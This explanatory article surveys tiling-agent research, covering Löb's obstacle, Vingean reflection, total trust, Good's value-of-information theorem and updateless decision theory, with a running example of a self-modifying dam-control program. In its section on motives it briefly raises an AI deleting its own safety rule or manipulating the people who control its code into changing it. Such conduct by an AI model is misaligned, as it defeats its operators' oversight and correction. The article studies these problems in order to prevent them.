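# Trust and deference in place of proof in tiling-agent research

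## Why tiling research moved from proof to expectation

Tiling research, a branch of theoretical AI safety, studies when an agent that can rewrite itself or build another agent will keep its current properties. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their agents accepted a change only if they had a formal proof that it was safe. Newer work, most of it since 2023, drops this requirement. Its agents leave a later decision to their successor when they expect the result to be at least as good as what they could arrange themselves.

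Suppose a program runs the gates of a dam. It must generate power without ever letting the reservoir rise past a marked line, and it can edit its own code. On Monday it considers replacing its planning routine with a faster one. The program that makes this choice is the *predecessor*, and the program that runs the gates on Tuesday, with whichever routine the predecessor left in place, is the *successor*. The two are usually one agent at different times, though a predecessor may also write a separate program for another dam. In the literature, such an agent's beliefs, expectations and preferences are the probabilities it holds and the scores it computes for its options.

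Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has done much of the recent work. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) defines a set of properties as one that *tiles* if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. The name comes from geometry, because the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a plane. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a property seldom tiles alone. For example, if the argument that the dam program will keep its rule about the marked line depends on the program forecasting rain competently, then competent forecasting must also survive every rewrite, or the argument fails at some later generation. Tiling theorems therefore usually concern a whole abstract description of an agent, including how it forms beliefs and makes choices.

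### What the results are for

Demski gives four motives for the research. The most direct is AI trusting AI. Designers want a system's safety properties to persist when it modifies itself. This matters even to designers who never intend to allow self-modification. If the dam program would delete its rule about the marked line given the chance, its operators have to keep working against it to prevent that. A system that can't edit its own code might also manipulate the people who can into making the change.

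If the predecessor is a person and the successor is a machine, tiling becomes a version of the alignment problem. The question is then whether people would have reason to wish that an AI built to a given specification were different. If the roles are reversed, the question concerns *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI that trusted its operators in the tiling sense would not want to interfere with their decisions about it.

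The remaining motive is to test decision theories, which are general rules for choosing among actions. If a theory's followers would replace it with another rule when they could, the theory is in some sense inconsistent. This test is hard to pass. Causal decision theory, which rates an action by its effects, fails it on Newcomb's Problem, in which an accurate predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

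These motives are separable. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski could imagine the AI-to-AI case being "entirely solved" without showing much about how humans can trust machines, because that case mostly concerns agents whose values someone has already specified. The human case is nonetheless the stated aim of the current work, according to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from MATS, an AI safety training programme. Very few people do this research. In 2024 Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was still working on it, and Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) describes a group of four mentees and a handful of regular attenders.

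### The proof criterion

The tiling agents of 2013 take an action only if they find a proof that it is safe. The proof must be in a fixed formal system *T*, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic. Building a successor is an action like any other, so an agent may build one only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. *Licensing* is the general word for a predecessor's acceptance of a successor, which for these agents requires a proof.

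No one expected real machines to work like this. Yudkowsky (2013), announcing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, gave a narrower reason for starting from proof: an agent that improves itself many times should not run an independent chance of disaster at each step. At one in a thousand per rewrite, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand rewrites is 63 percent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves this kind of risk, whereas a proof removes it so long as its axioms are true. A rewrite also happens inside a computer chip, which is about as predictable an environment as an agent will ever meet.

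Yudkowsky compared the exercise to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but someone who could not give it would be confused about chess and have no hope of building a practical player.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

The simplest version of the proof criterion fails at once, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "*T* proves φ". Since *T* can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic, and *T* can reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

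If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

*T* can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for those φ that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, since anyone who uses *T* presumably thinks that whatever it proves is true. In the best-known special case, φ is a contradiction. Then □φ → φ amounts to "*T* proves no contradiction", so if *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers in the same chapter as Löb's theorem.

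The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, constructed so that L is equivalent to "□L → φ". If □L holds, then *T* also proves the equivalent conditional, □L → φ. Provable statements are also provably provable (□L → □□L), so *T* proves both the conditional and its antecedent, and hence φ. That gives □φ, and φ follows by the theorem's hypothesis, □φ → φ. *T* has now derived φ from □L, so it has proved "□L → φ", which is equivalent to L. *T* therefore proves L, so □L holds, and φ follows.

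Now let the dam program try to license a successor that uses the same *T* and the same rule.

1. The predecessor reads the successor's code and sees that it performs an action b only after finding a proof that b is safe. So *T* proves: if the successor does b, then □Safe(b).
2. To license the successor, the predecessor needs *T* to prove something else: if the successor does b, then Safe(b), whatever b may be.
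3. The missing link is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every b. This is the claim that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves the link for a given b only if it already proves Safe(b). If it proved the link for every b, it would prove every action safe, including opening all the gates above a town.

The predecessor must either adopt a system so permissive that "provably safe" means nothing or refuse to license an exact copy of itself by this argument. This dilemma is the *Löbian obstacle*. A predecessor can escape it by using a stronger system than its successor's, because the stronger system can contain an axiom that everything the weaker one proves is true. The successor must then choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the agents are meant to improve themselves. Yudkowsky and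 Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but by their own account these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

### Trust without prediction

The predecessor could get around Löb's theorem by proving Safe(b) directly in *T* for each action b the successor might take. But it would then have done all the successor's thinking in advance, so there would be little point in having a successor.

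The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, rules out such solutions. It requires an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

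Chess programs show that trust of this kind is possible. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played at its level themselves. They still approved of the program because they knew in the abstract that it was searching for winning moves. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* applies the same idea to a single player over time. A player who decides to think about a position for another minute cannot know what they will find, but they would not keep thinking if they believed the extra thought would be aimed at losing.

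Proof has an advantage here because a theorem of the form "whatever the successor does will be safe" covers every action without specifying any. The principle requires exactly this kind of abstract knowledge, so any replacement for proof had to be equally general.

### Armstrong's remark

The idea that probability might do better than proof is nearly as old as the obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit it to Stuart Armstrong, who observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The theorem no longer holds if "*T* proves φ" is replaced with "the reasoner gives φ a probability of at least 0.9".

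Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilities. As a counterexample, let φ be the false statement 1 + 1 = 3. A reasoner that can prove φ false, and knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, can prove that φ's probability is below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the reasoner would then have to prove that 1 + 1 = 3, which it does not. A proof-based system cannot dismiss the antecedent in this way, because although it can refute 1 + 1 = 3, by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that it will never also prove it.

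The original proof breaks at the step from □L to □□L, which passes from a probability to a probability about that probability. A reasoner cannot know its own probabilities exactly. For example, if it gives the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.3" a probability of 0.3, the sentence is false, but if it gives it 0.29, the sentence is true. Consistent self-knowledge therefore needs a margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. This margin enters at the step to □□L and leaves the argument just short of its conclusion. Armstrong took this to mean that identical probabilistic systems could trust one another to within an arbitrarily small bound.

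That removed a reason for thinking trust impossible, but it did not produce an agent, a decision rule, or a theorem that agents with the rule would keep it. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. The probability theory behind the remark was also hard to use, because Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that suitable probability assignments exist but not how to compute one. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a note on that work, Yudkowsky declined to call the obstacle resolved until there was a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

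A further difficulty is that new information can undo a licence based on probability. Logical proof is monotonic, meaning that added premises never overturn a proved conclusion, but new evidence can lower a probability as well as raise it. Monday's program may assign a 99 percent probability to a certain gate setting being safe, and Tuesday's program, after a night of rain, may assign it 40 percent. An agreement between the two programs about which actions count as "probably safe" would have to allow for such changes, and Yudkowsky listed this in 2013 among the problems the tiling paper left unsolved.

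### The assumption of logical omniscience

The standard theory of rational choice was the natural framework for a probabilistic successor test. In this theory, an agent starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it holds before making any observations. It assigns each outcome a number called its *utility*. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these utilities weighted by probability, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. A *conditional expectation* is the same kind of average, calculated by assuming that some further statement is true, for instance that the gates are open.

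Expected utility theory is flawed as a model of trust between unequal agents because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent already knows every consequence of what it believes. Such an agent knows the 10^100th digit of π, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Likewise, if it knows its successor's code, it knows what the successor will do on every possible input. It can be unsure about the weather, but not about how the successor would respond to any given weather. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares concluded in 2015 that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle. According to MIRI's announcement, they kept formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they doubted that any real agent would rely on proof alone.

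Researchers at MIRI found a way for agents with ordinary probabilities to hold beliefs about themselves. They used an imaginary device, the *reflective oracle*, that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Demski objects in *Seeking Collaborators* that this makes trust too easy. An agent that can look up everything its successor will do doesn't need abstract reasons to trust it, and no one knows how to build such an oracle.

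A better candidate arrived in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published the theory of *logical inductors*. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical and other sentences and revises them as it computes. The older standard of rationality for beliefs was that no bookmaker, even a logically omniscient one, should be able to sell the agent a set of bets certain to lose. A logical inductor meets the weaker standard that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited loss. It can therefore be reasonable while still unsure what a program will output, even if it has the program's code. This gave tiling research a form of probability that fits the Vingean principle, though the simplest theorems about trust still assume omniscience and leave removing that assumption to later work.

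### Judging a successor by expectation

With probabilities in place of proofs, the predecessor can assess whether it expects its successor to judge at least as well as it does. The dam example shows how this comparison works. On Monday evening the program gives a storm overnight a probability of 0.3. It scores a dry night at 10 with the gates closed and 4 with them open, since open gates waste water. It scores a storm at 6 with the gates open and 0 with them closed, since closed gates would lead to a flood. If the program has to choose the gates' position now, opening them has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6 and keeping them closed has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it keeps them closed.

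It could also leave the choice to its successor, which will check a rain gauge at midnight and open the gates if the gauge indicates a storm. If the gauge is wrong one time in ten, handing over the choice has an expected value of 0.3 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.7 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) = 8.2. The predecessor prefers this to anything it could do immediately, even though it doesn't know whether the gates will be open or closed at one in the morning.

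A proof criterion that counted floods as unsafe would have rejected this successor, because there is a 3 percent chance that a storm comes and the gauge misses it. Over thirty such nights, the chance of at least one flood is about 60 percent, and this kind of accumulating risk is what led Yudkowsky to proof. An agent that uses expectation still faces the risk, but weighs it against the alternatives, and its utilities determine how much risk is too much. If a flood scores −200 instead of 0, the handover is worth only 2.2 and the predecessor does better to open the gates itself. The safety of an expectation-based licence therefore depends heavily on how good the agent's probabilities and utilities are, whereas the proof-based licence depended on true axioms. Demski came to think the change worthwhile and lost interest in the Löbian approach, though he still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter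 for cooperation between agents.

"Judging at least as well" has two readings, and theorems about one do not automatically carry over to the other. In *delegation*, the predecessor prefers letting the successor decide to deciding for itself. In *endorsement*, the predecessor does not strictly prefer to change the successor's decision procedure. The dam program delegates to the successor with the faulty gauge because handing over is worth 8.2 and deciding for itself is worth 7. It does not endorse that successor if it could also recalibrate the gauge, because a perfect gauge would raise the value of handing over to 8.8. A predecessor can also endorse a successor without delegating to it. If the gauge is wrong four times in ten, handing over is worth only 6.4, so the predecessor would rather keep the gates closed. But if the only available modification would make the gauge even worse, it would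 not want to modify the successor either.

As the example suggests, endorsement means little until someone specifies which modifications are available. Demski and colleagues define trust relative to a stated set of possible modifications. The "trustor" trusts the "trustee" when it does not prefer to modify the trustee in any of these ways. In their formal model, a modification fixes in advance how the agent will respond to certain observations. With modifications like these, the two readings are close, because an agent that does not want to fix a later response is content to leave it to its later self.

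Under many ordinary decision rules, an agent would not endorse its own future use of the rule. Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *counterfactual mugging* shows how this happens. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an *updateful* agent, which chooses using beliefs conditioned on what it has observed, refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would want to rewrite itself so that it paid, which means it does not endorse its successor.

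*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent chooses the response to an observation that looks best from its prior, without updating on the observation. It pays the $10, and its earlier self has nothing to correct. UDT is therefore the obvious candidate for a theory that tiles, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for it before their own 2025 sketches, which prove endorsement under a list of assumptions. Work on delegation starts instead from a condition called *total trust*. One agent totally trusts another if learning only that the other's estimate of a quantity is at least *t* would bring its own estimate to at least *t*.

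## Total trust: preferring that another decide for you

Total trust comes from philosophy, where it grew out of the question of what it takes for one person to defer to another who knows better. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) introduced the condition and proved the main theorems about it. Its "expert" can be a person, a body of evidence or one's own future self. In tiling, the expert is the successor, and the predecessor defers to it.

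A predecessor doesn't know what its successor will believe, because that depends on what happens in the meantime. The theory represents this uncertainty with a finite list of possible worlds. The successor has a definite set of probabilities in each world, and the predecessor has a single set over all the worlds. A *quantity* is any number that depends on the world, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the utility of opening the gates. "It rains" is also a quantity, equal to 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so an estimate of it is a probability of rain.

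Write E[X] for the predecessor's estimate of X, meaning its expectation, and F(X) for the successor's. The predecessor knows E[X] but is usually unsure of F(X), which varies from world to world. It totally trusts the successor if, for every quantity X and every threshold t that F(X) has some chance of reaching,

E[X | F(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Because −X is also a quantity, the rule applies to it too, so if the predecessor learns only that F(X) is at most t, its estimate of X becomes at most t.

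### A forecaster who is slightly overconfident

*Local Trust*, a blog post that presents part of the paper, has an example small enough to check by hand. Alice always forecasts the probability of rain as 100, 75, 25 or 0 percent. The table shows what a listener believes about her. Its last column is the average result, on days with each forecast, of a bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't.

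| Alice's forecast | Share of days | Rain follows | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | +28 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | −2 |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | −47 |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | −72 |

Before hearing Alice, the listener gives rain a probability of 40 percent. After learning only that her forecast is at least 75 percent, the listener moves to exactly 75 percent, because the rare days when she is certain make up for her overconfidence on the other days. After learning only that it is at most 25 percent, the listener drops to about 17 percent. The listener's probability also satisfies the bound at every other threshold, so the listener totally trusts Alice about rain.

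The bet is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 72 percent. A listener who decides alone declines it and gets 0. Alice would accept it whenever her probability of rain is 75 or 100 percent. Letting her decide therefore has an expected value of (1/15 × 28) + (1/3 × −2) = 1.2, even though she accepts a slightly bad bet on a third of all days. Whatever the stakes, the listener expects to do at least as well by letting Alice choose as by deciding alone.

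The listener does better still by hearing the forecast first and then deciding. It will then accept only when Alice is certain, which is worth 1/15 × 28, or about 1.87. So a listener who totally trusts Alice considers her a better judge than itself before it hears her forecast, but not after. In the terms of the dam example, the listener would delegate to Alice but would not endorse her if it could make her treat her own 75 percent as 70.

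### From estimates to decisions

The paper's central theorem generalizes this to any decision with finitely many options, each of which has a definite utility in each world. The successor chooses the option with the highest expected utility by its own probabilities. The predecessor totally trusts the successor if and only if, in every such decision, the predecessor expects this choice to do at least as well as any option it could pick now. Dorst and colleagues compare this preference to granting someone power of attorney.

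One half of the theorem has a short proof, which shows that if trust fails, there is a decision the predecessor would rather make itself. Suppose that for some X and t, the predecessor would estimate X at some a < t on learning that F(X) is at least t. We can choose a number s between a and t, close enough to t that the successor's estimate is never between s and t. If the successor must choose between X and a sure payment of s, it takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t. In those worlds the predecessor expects X to be worth only a, and in all the others the successor gets s. The predecessor therefore expects less than s from delegating, when it could get s by taking the sure payment itself.

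To illustrate the construction, suppose rain followed only 60 percent of Alice's 75 percent forecasts. It would then rain after only two-thirds of her forecasts of 75 percent or more, so trust would fail at that threshold. Let X pay 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and let the sure payment be 72. Choosing X over the sure payment is equivalent to taking the bet in the table. Alice would still take the bet when her forecast was 75 percent, so delegating to her would now lose about 2.1 on average.

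Proving the other half, that total trust is enough for every decision, takes several pages of geometry. The result also depends on the condition covering all quantities, not only probabilities. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be enough to follow the expert's probabilities, including conditional ones. Two co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample with three worlds, to which the predecessor gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert's probabilities meet Dorst's condition, but the two disagree about a gamble that pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The predecessor values it at −0.26, while the expert, whatever its probabilities turn out to be, values it at 0.3 or more and accepts. Total trust excludes this expert because the gamble is a quantity, and the predecessor knows in advance that they disagree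 about it.

If the predecessor does not totally trust its successor, a bookmaker can also exploit the pair. The bookmaker can offer one set of bets before the handover and another afterwards, always with the option not to bet, so that the two agents together lose in every world even though each makes the best choice by its own probabilities. No such offer exists if the predecessor totally trusts its successor.

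### Why more evidence earns trust

The most common reason to trust a successor is that it will have seen more evidence. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this result in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

The argument compares two ways of combining the same numbers. Let e range over the possible pieces of evidence and a over the options, and let U(a) be the utility of a.

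Deciding now: maxₐ Σₑ Pr(e) · E[U(a) | e]

Looking first: Σₑ Pr(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e]

An agent that decides now must use one option for every e, while an agent that looks first can use the best option for each e. It could still use the same option for every e, so the value of looking first can't be smaller than the value of deciding now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. The government does at least as well if it can choose the best tax regime for each state as it does if it must impose a single regime on the whole country.

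The dam program's successor earns trust in this way if it starts from the predecessor's prior and *conditions* on the gauge reading, meaning that it adopts the probabilities the predecessor already assigned given that reading. The quality of the gauge then matters less. The earlier successor whose gauge was wrong four times in ten did worse than keeping the gates closed only because it treated every reading as correct. If it had conditioned on a storm reading instead, it would have put the probability of a storm at only 39 percent, left the gates closed and done as well as the predecessor deciding alone. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) explicitly connects Good's result to tiling, suggesting that it can be read as an agent's trust in a better-informed version of itself, a counterpart of Vingean reflection for statistical information.

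Good's proof makes strong assumptions about learning. The predecessor must be certain that its successor will condition correctly and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them update on the opposite of whatever they observe, and so has no reason to want observations. Observing must also not change the relevant facts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the assumptions more formally: the state of the world must not depend on the act, the agent must be consistent over time, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution that adds up correctly even over infinitely many cases.

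A less obvious assumption is that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, so the successor can tell which it has received. Ahmed and Salow test this with an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A viewer can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, but doesn't know that this is exactly what they have learned. If they knew that, they could work out that the hand is at 53, because no other position gives that evidence.

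Now suppose someone sells two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, the viewer values each ticket at 50 cents and buys neither. After looking at an odd position, the viewer considers two even positions and one odd one possible, gives "even" a probability of two thirds, and buys the losing ticket. At an even position, the viewer buys the "odd" ticket for the same reason, and so loses 60 cents every time. Before looking, the viewer would therefore rather make the decision than leave it to their later self, even though the later self has strictly more evidence. Total trust correctly fails here, because the later self's probability of "even" reaches two thirds only when the position is odd.

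Philosophers disagree about whether perception ever works like this, and some hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. The possibility is harder to dismiss for a computer program, because having more data does not guarantee that the program correctly represents which data it has.

### Reflection, and experts who doubt themselves

*Reflection*, the older account of deference, is stricter than total trust. It requires a predecessor that learns the successor's exact probabilities to adopt them as its own. Skyrms shows that reflection is enough for Good's theorem, which means the predecessor expects the successor to decide at least as well as the predecessor would. This holds even if the successor has learned something it could never put into words, or has gained no outside evidence and only thought harder.

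Reflection breaks down when an expert is *modest*, meaning unsure that its own probabilities are the expert ones. Suppose the predecessor gives equal probability to a storm and a dry night. Its successor will give a storm 90 percent probability on a stormy night and 20 percent on a dry one. The successor knows this pattern but cannot observe its own probabilities. On a stormy night, it therefore gives 10 percent probability to the night being dry and its own probability of a storm being 20 percent.

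If the predecessor learns that the successor gives a storm a probability of 0.9, it can conclude that there is a storm, because the successor gives that figure only when there is one. The predecessor's own probability then becomes 1, but reflection requires 0.9. The same conflict arises with any modest expert. Such an expert gives the statement "these are the expert's probabilities" a probability below 1, but anyone who learns that the statement is true must give it a probability of 1. So nobody can satisfy reflection while leaving open that the expert might be modest.

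It would be odd to refuse this successor control of the gates, though, since its probabilities are closer to the truth than the predecessor's whether or not there is a storm. Total trust allows the handover. When the predecessor learns that the successor's probability of a storm is at least 90 percent, it raises its own to 100 percent. This is above the threshold, and the definition allows the predecessor to be more confident than the successor. Tiling research needs this flexibility because a program that reasons about its own probabilities can know them only to within a margin of error, as Armstrong's argument about Löb's theorem already required.

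Several philosophers had proposed a different repair, known as New Reflection, under which someone who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt those the expert would have if it also learned its own probabilities. This condition permits deference to modest experts, but also to some terrible ones. For example, a successor might give a storm a probability of 20 percent when there is one and 80 percent when there isn't. If the successor and its predecessor both learned which probability the successor had given, each would work out the weather with certainty, so they would agree and the condition would hold. But without that information, the successor takes the wrong side of every even bet on the weather, so total trust excludes it.

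Dorst and colleagues also worked out what condition a modest expert's probabilities must meet for the expert to be trustworthy. Each set of probabilities the expert might have must be a weighted average of what it would think if it learned that those probabilities were its own and the other sets it considers possible. The successor with the 90 percent figure meets this condition, because 0.9 lies between 1 (what it would think if it knew its own probabilities) and 0.2 (the other candidate). The perverse successor fails, because its 0.2 does not lie between 1 and 0.8.

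The predecessor's own probabilities must be an average of the ones the successor might have. A predecessor that started with a 95 percent probability of a storm could not totally trust a successor whose figure will be either 90 or 20, because it would know in advance that the successor's figure would be lower. A trusted expert that is certain of something must also be certain that it is certain. The clock viewer breaks this rule. When the hand is at 53, they are certain that it is from 52 to 54, but they also give a one-in-three chance that it is at 54, in which case they would be certain that it is from 53 to 55.

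A reader of the blog series that includes *Local Trust* liked the trust condition but doubted that there is any fact about who is an expert, and asked whether the theory needed one. The reply from the authors' side was that it doesn't, because the theory describes how one agent's probabilities relate to another probability function that the agent doesn't know, and "expert" is a label for that function. This seems right, and it suits tiling well. The unknown function can be whatever probabilities the successor turns out to have, so the predecessor doesn't first have to decide whether the successor is an expert.

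### Trust as expected accuracy

Suppose a predecessor cares only about having true beliefs, and scores each estimate by a penalty that grows with distance from the truth. Dorst and colleagues count a scoring method as reasonable if every agent expects its own estimate to receive a lower penalty than any other fixed number. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error does not, because an agent that is 60 percent sure of rain would expect a lower penalty from reporting 100 percent than from reporting 60 percent. Their second main theorem is that the predecessor totally trusts the successor about a quantity if and only if it expects the successor's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own under every reasonable method.

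One direction follows from the result about decisions. Adopting an estimate is itself a choice, with accuracy as the payoff, so an agent that would hand over all its decisions would hand over this one. The reverse holds only if accuracy is compared under every scoring method. The worse Alice's 75 percent forecasts come true 60 percent of the time. Her expected squared error is about 0.16, much better than the 0.23 for a listener who always gives the overall chance of rain, yet the listener is right not to let her decide the 28-to-72 bet. The problem would show up under a scoring method that puts most of its weight on whether an estimate falls on the correct side of 72 percent.

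Some philosophers hold that squared error is the only legitimate measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an expert to be more accurate is not enough to justify delegating to it. Dorst and colleagues take the equivalence as some reason to accept many measures. A good average score does not justify handing decisions to a successor, because a system can score well overall and still be unreliable at the threshold on which a decision depends. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the equivalence from measures that score single quantities to measures that score all of an agent's estimates together.

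### Global and local trust

Total trust as first defined is *global*, since it covers every quantity. Few experts deserve trust that broad. People rely on a weather service for rain but would ignore its forecasts of share prices. *Local* trust restricts the condition to chosen quantities, such as those that depend only on tomorrow's weather. If local trust concerns a single quantity, its definition has to include both the upward and the downward inequality, because the downward one no longer follows from the upward one.

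If an expert is certain of its own probabilities, global total trust in it is equivalent to reflection. Local trust can hold without reflection even then. Alice, for example, may know her own forecasts perfectly, yet a listener who trusts her locally adopts a probability of 70 percent on hearing her say "75 percent."

One reader of *Local Trust* asked what was local about the example, since it involves only rain and Alice's forecasts. Alice is an expert on rain but not on her own calibration, so global trust fails for statements that involve her forecasts. One such statement is "it rains and Alice's forecast is 75 percent". If Alice knows her own forecast, she gives this statement 75 percent on days when she forecasts 75 percent, and zero on all others. When the listener learns that her estimate of it is at least 75 percent, the listener's own estimate is only 70 percent, below the 75 percent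 threshold. The listener should therefore not let Alice decide on a bet that is valid only on her 75 percent days, because she would accept it and it loses 2 on average on those days.

A predecessor that hands over a single task therefore needs less trust in its successor than one that hands over everything. If the dam program trusts a successor about water levels, it can leave the gates to that successor even if it distrusts the successor's assessment of its own reliability, as long as no payoff depends on that assessment. The mathematics is less complete for the local case. Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone willing to delegate every decision about a question must have local total trust on that question, but in 2021 they could only conjecture the converse.

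### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem about decisions combines the successor's probabilities with the predecessor's utilities. A successor that forecasts excellently but prefers floods would satisfy total trust and still operate the gates disastrously. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) extends the approach to agents with different utilities.

The theorem also assumes that each option has a fixed utility in each world, regardless of who chooses it or how they came to choose it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases in which this assumption fails. In the simplest, a reader who enjoys crime novels for the suspense is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary of the novel would inform the choice but also spoil the novel.

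Predictors cause subtler problems. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent will choose between a black and a white box, and can first look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it foresaw the agent looking, or $2 in the white box if it foresaw the agent not looking. The agent thinks both equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor foresaw this and take the black box, which, before looking, it values at only 50 cents. So a causal decision theorist prefers not to look, even though looking is free and the weather has nothing to do with the boxes. Skyrms describes a similar refusal by followers of *evidential* decision theory, who rate an act by how good the news of it would be. They decline a free look into the closed box in Newcomb's Problem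 because they expect that after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. The predecessor totally trusts its successor about the coin, since the successor has the same prior plus one more fact. Yet it would still rather bind the successor to pay, and no improvement in the successor's beliefs would remove that conflict.

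## The 2025 tiling theorem for updateless agents

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the conflict in counterfactual mugging by changing how the agent chooses. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents following either of two versions of UDT do not strictly prefer to modify themselves. The theorems concern endorsement because they compare leaving the successor's responses alone with fixing some of them in advance. Demski and colleagues present them as preliminary mathematical sketches that they hope will be developed further.

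### Why a refusing agent would rewrite itself

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) uses higher stakes than the version given earlier and swaps the sides of the coin. Omega asks the agent for $100 on tails, and on heads gives it $10,000 if it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose an updateful agent hears the rules on Sunday and Omega tosses the coin on Monday. The agent would refuse to pay after tails, so leaving its code alone is worth $0, while an edit that makes it pay is worth $4,950. Nesov mentions a cruder way to get the same result, a contract with a third party that costs the agent $1,000 if it refuses. In Nesov's own puzzle, neither option is available because Omega explains the game only after the coin has landed, so the agent pays only if its ordinary way of making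 decisions leads it to.

UDT does lead it to pay, so for a UDT agent, editing and not editing on Sunday are both worth $4,950.

An agent that chooses from its prior can still respond to evidence, and in many problems it acts just as an updateful agent would. A UDT version of the dam program picks its response to a storm reading by how well that response would do across all the possibilities in its prior. The response matters only in the possibilities where the gauge gives that reading, and a storm is likely in those, so the program opens the gates.

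Demski and colleagues use a coin of unknown bias to show when UDT treats observations as evidence. Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips before the real one, and the agent stands to lose $10 or gain $100. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after those particular flips, UDT uses them as evidence and pays if the probability of the losing side, given the flips, is below 10/11. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT pays regardless of how the practice flips landed.

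### How an edit appears in the formal model

The model has a set of observations and, for each one, a set of available actions. Memory counts as part of the observation. A *policy* is a table that assigns an action to every observation, and a *policy point* is one entry in the table, such as "at a storm reading, open the gates".

Self-modifying actions form a separate class. Each one forces a list of policy points and always succeeds. If Monday's program edits its code to open the gates at a storm reading, it will open them at that reading, whatever it would otherwise have done. The change an edit makes can't depend on the current policy. Demski and colleagues regard the list as a simplification, since a real agent would edit its source code, which would then change its responses. A follow-up paper from later in 2025 drops the guaranteed effects and gives every action some chance of disrupting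 the agent.

Every self-modifying action also has a twin that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For a robot that rewires its circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is pretending to solder. Any policy with edits can therefore be turned into one without them, called the *effective policy*. The conversion replaces each edit with its twin, writes the forced entries directly into the table, and repeats if a forced entry is itself an edit. For example, "edit on Monday, and keep the gates closed at a storm reading" might become "pretend to edit on Monday, and open the gates at a storm reading", which produces the same outward behaviour.

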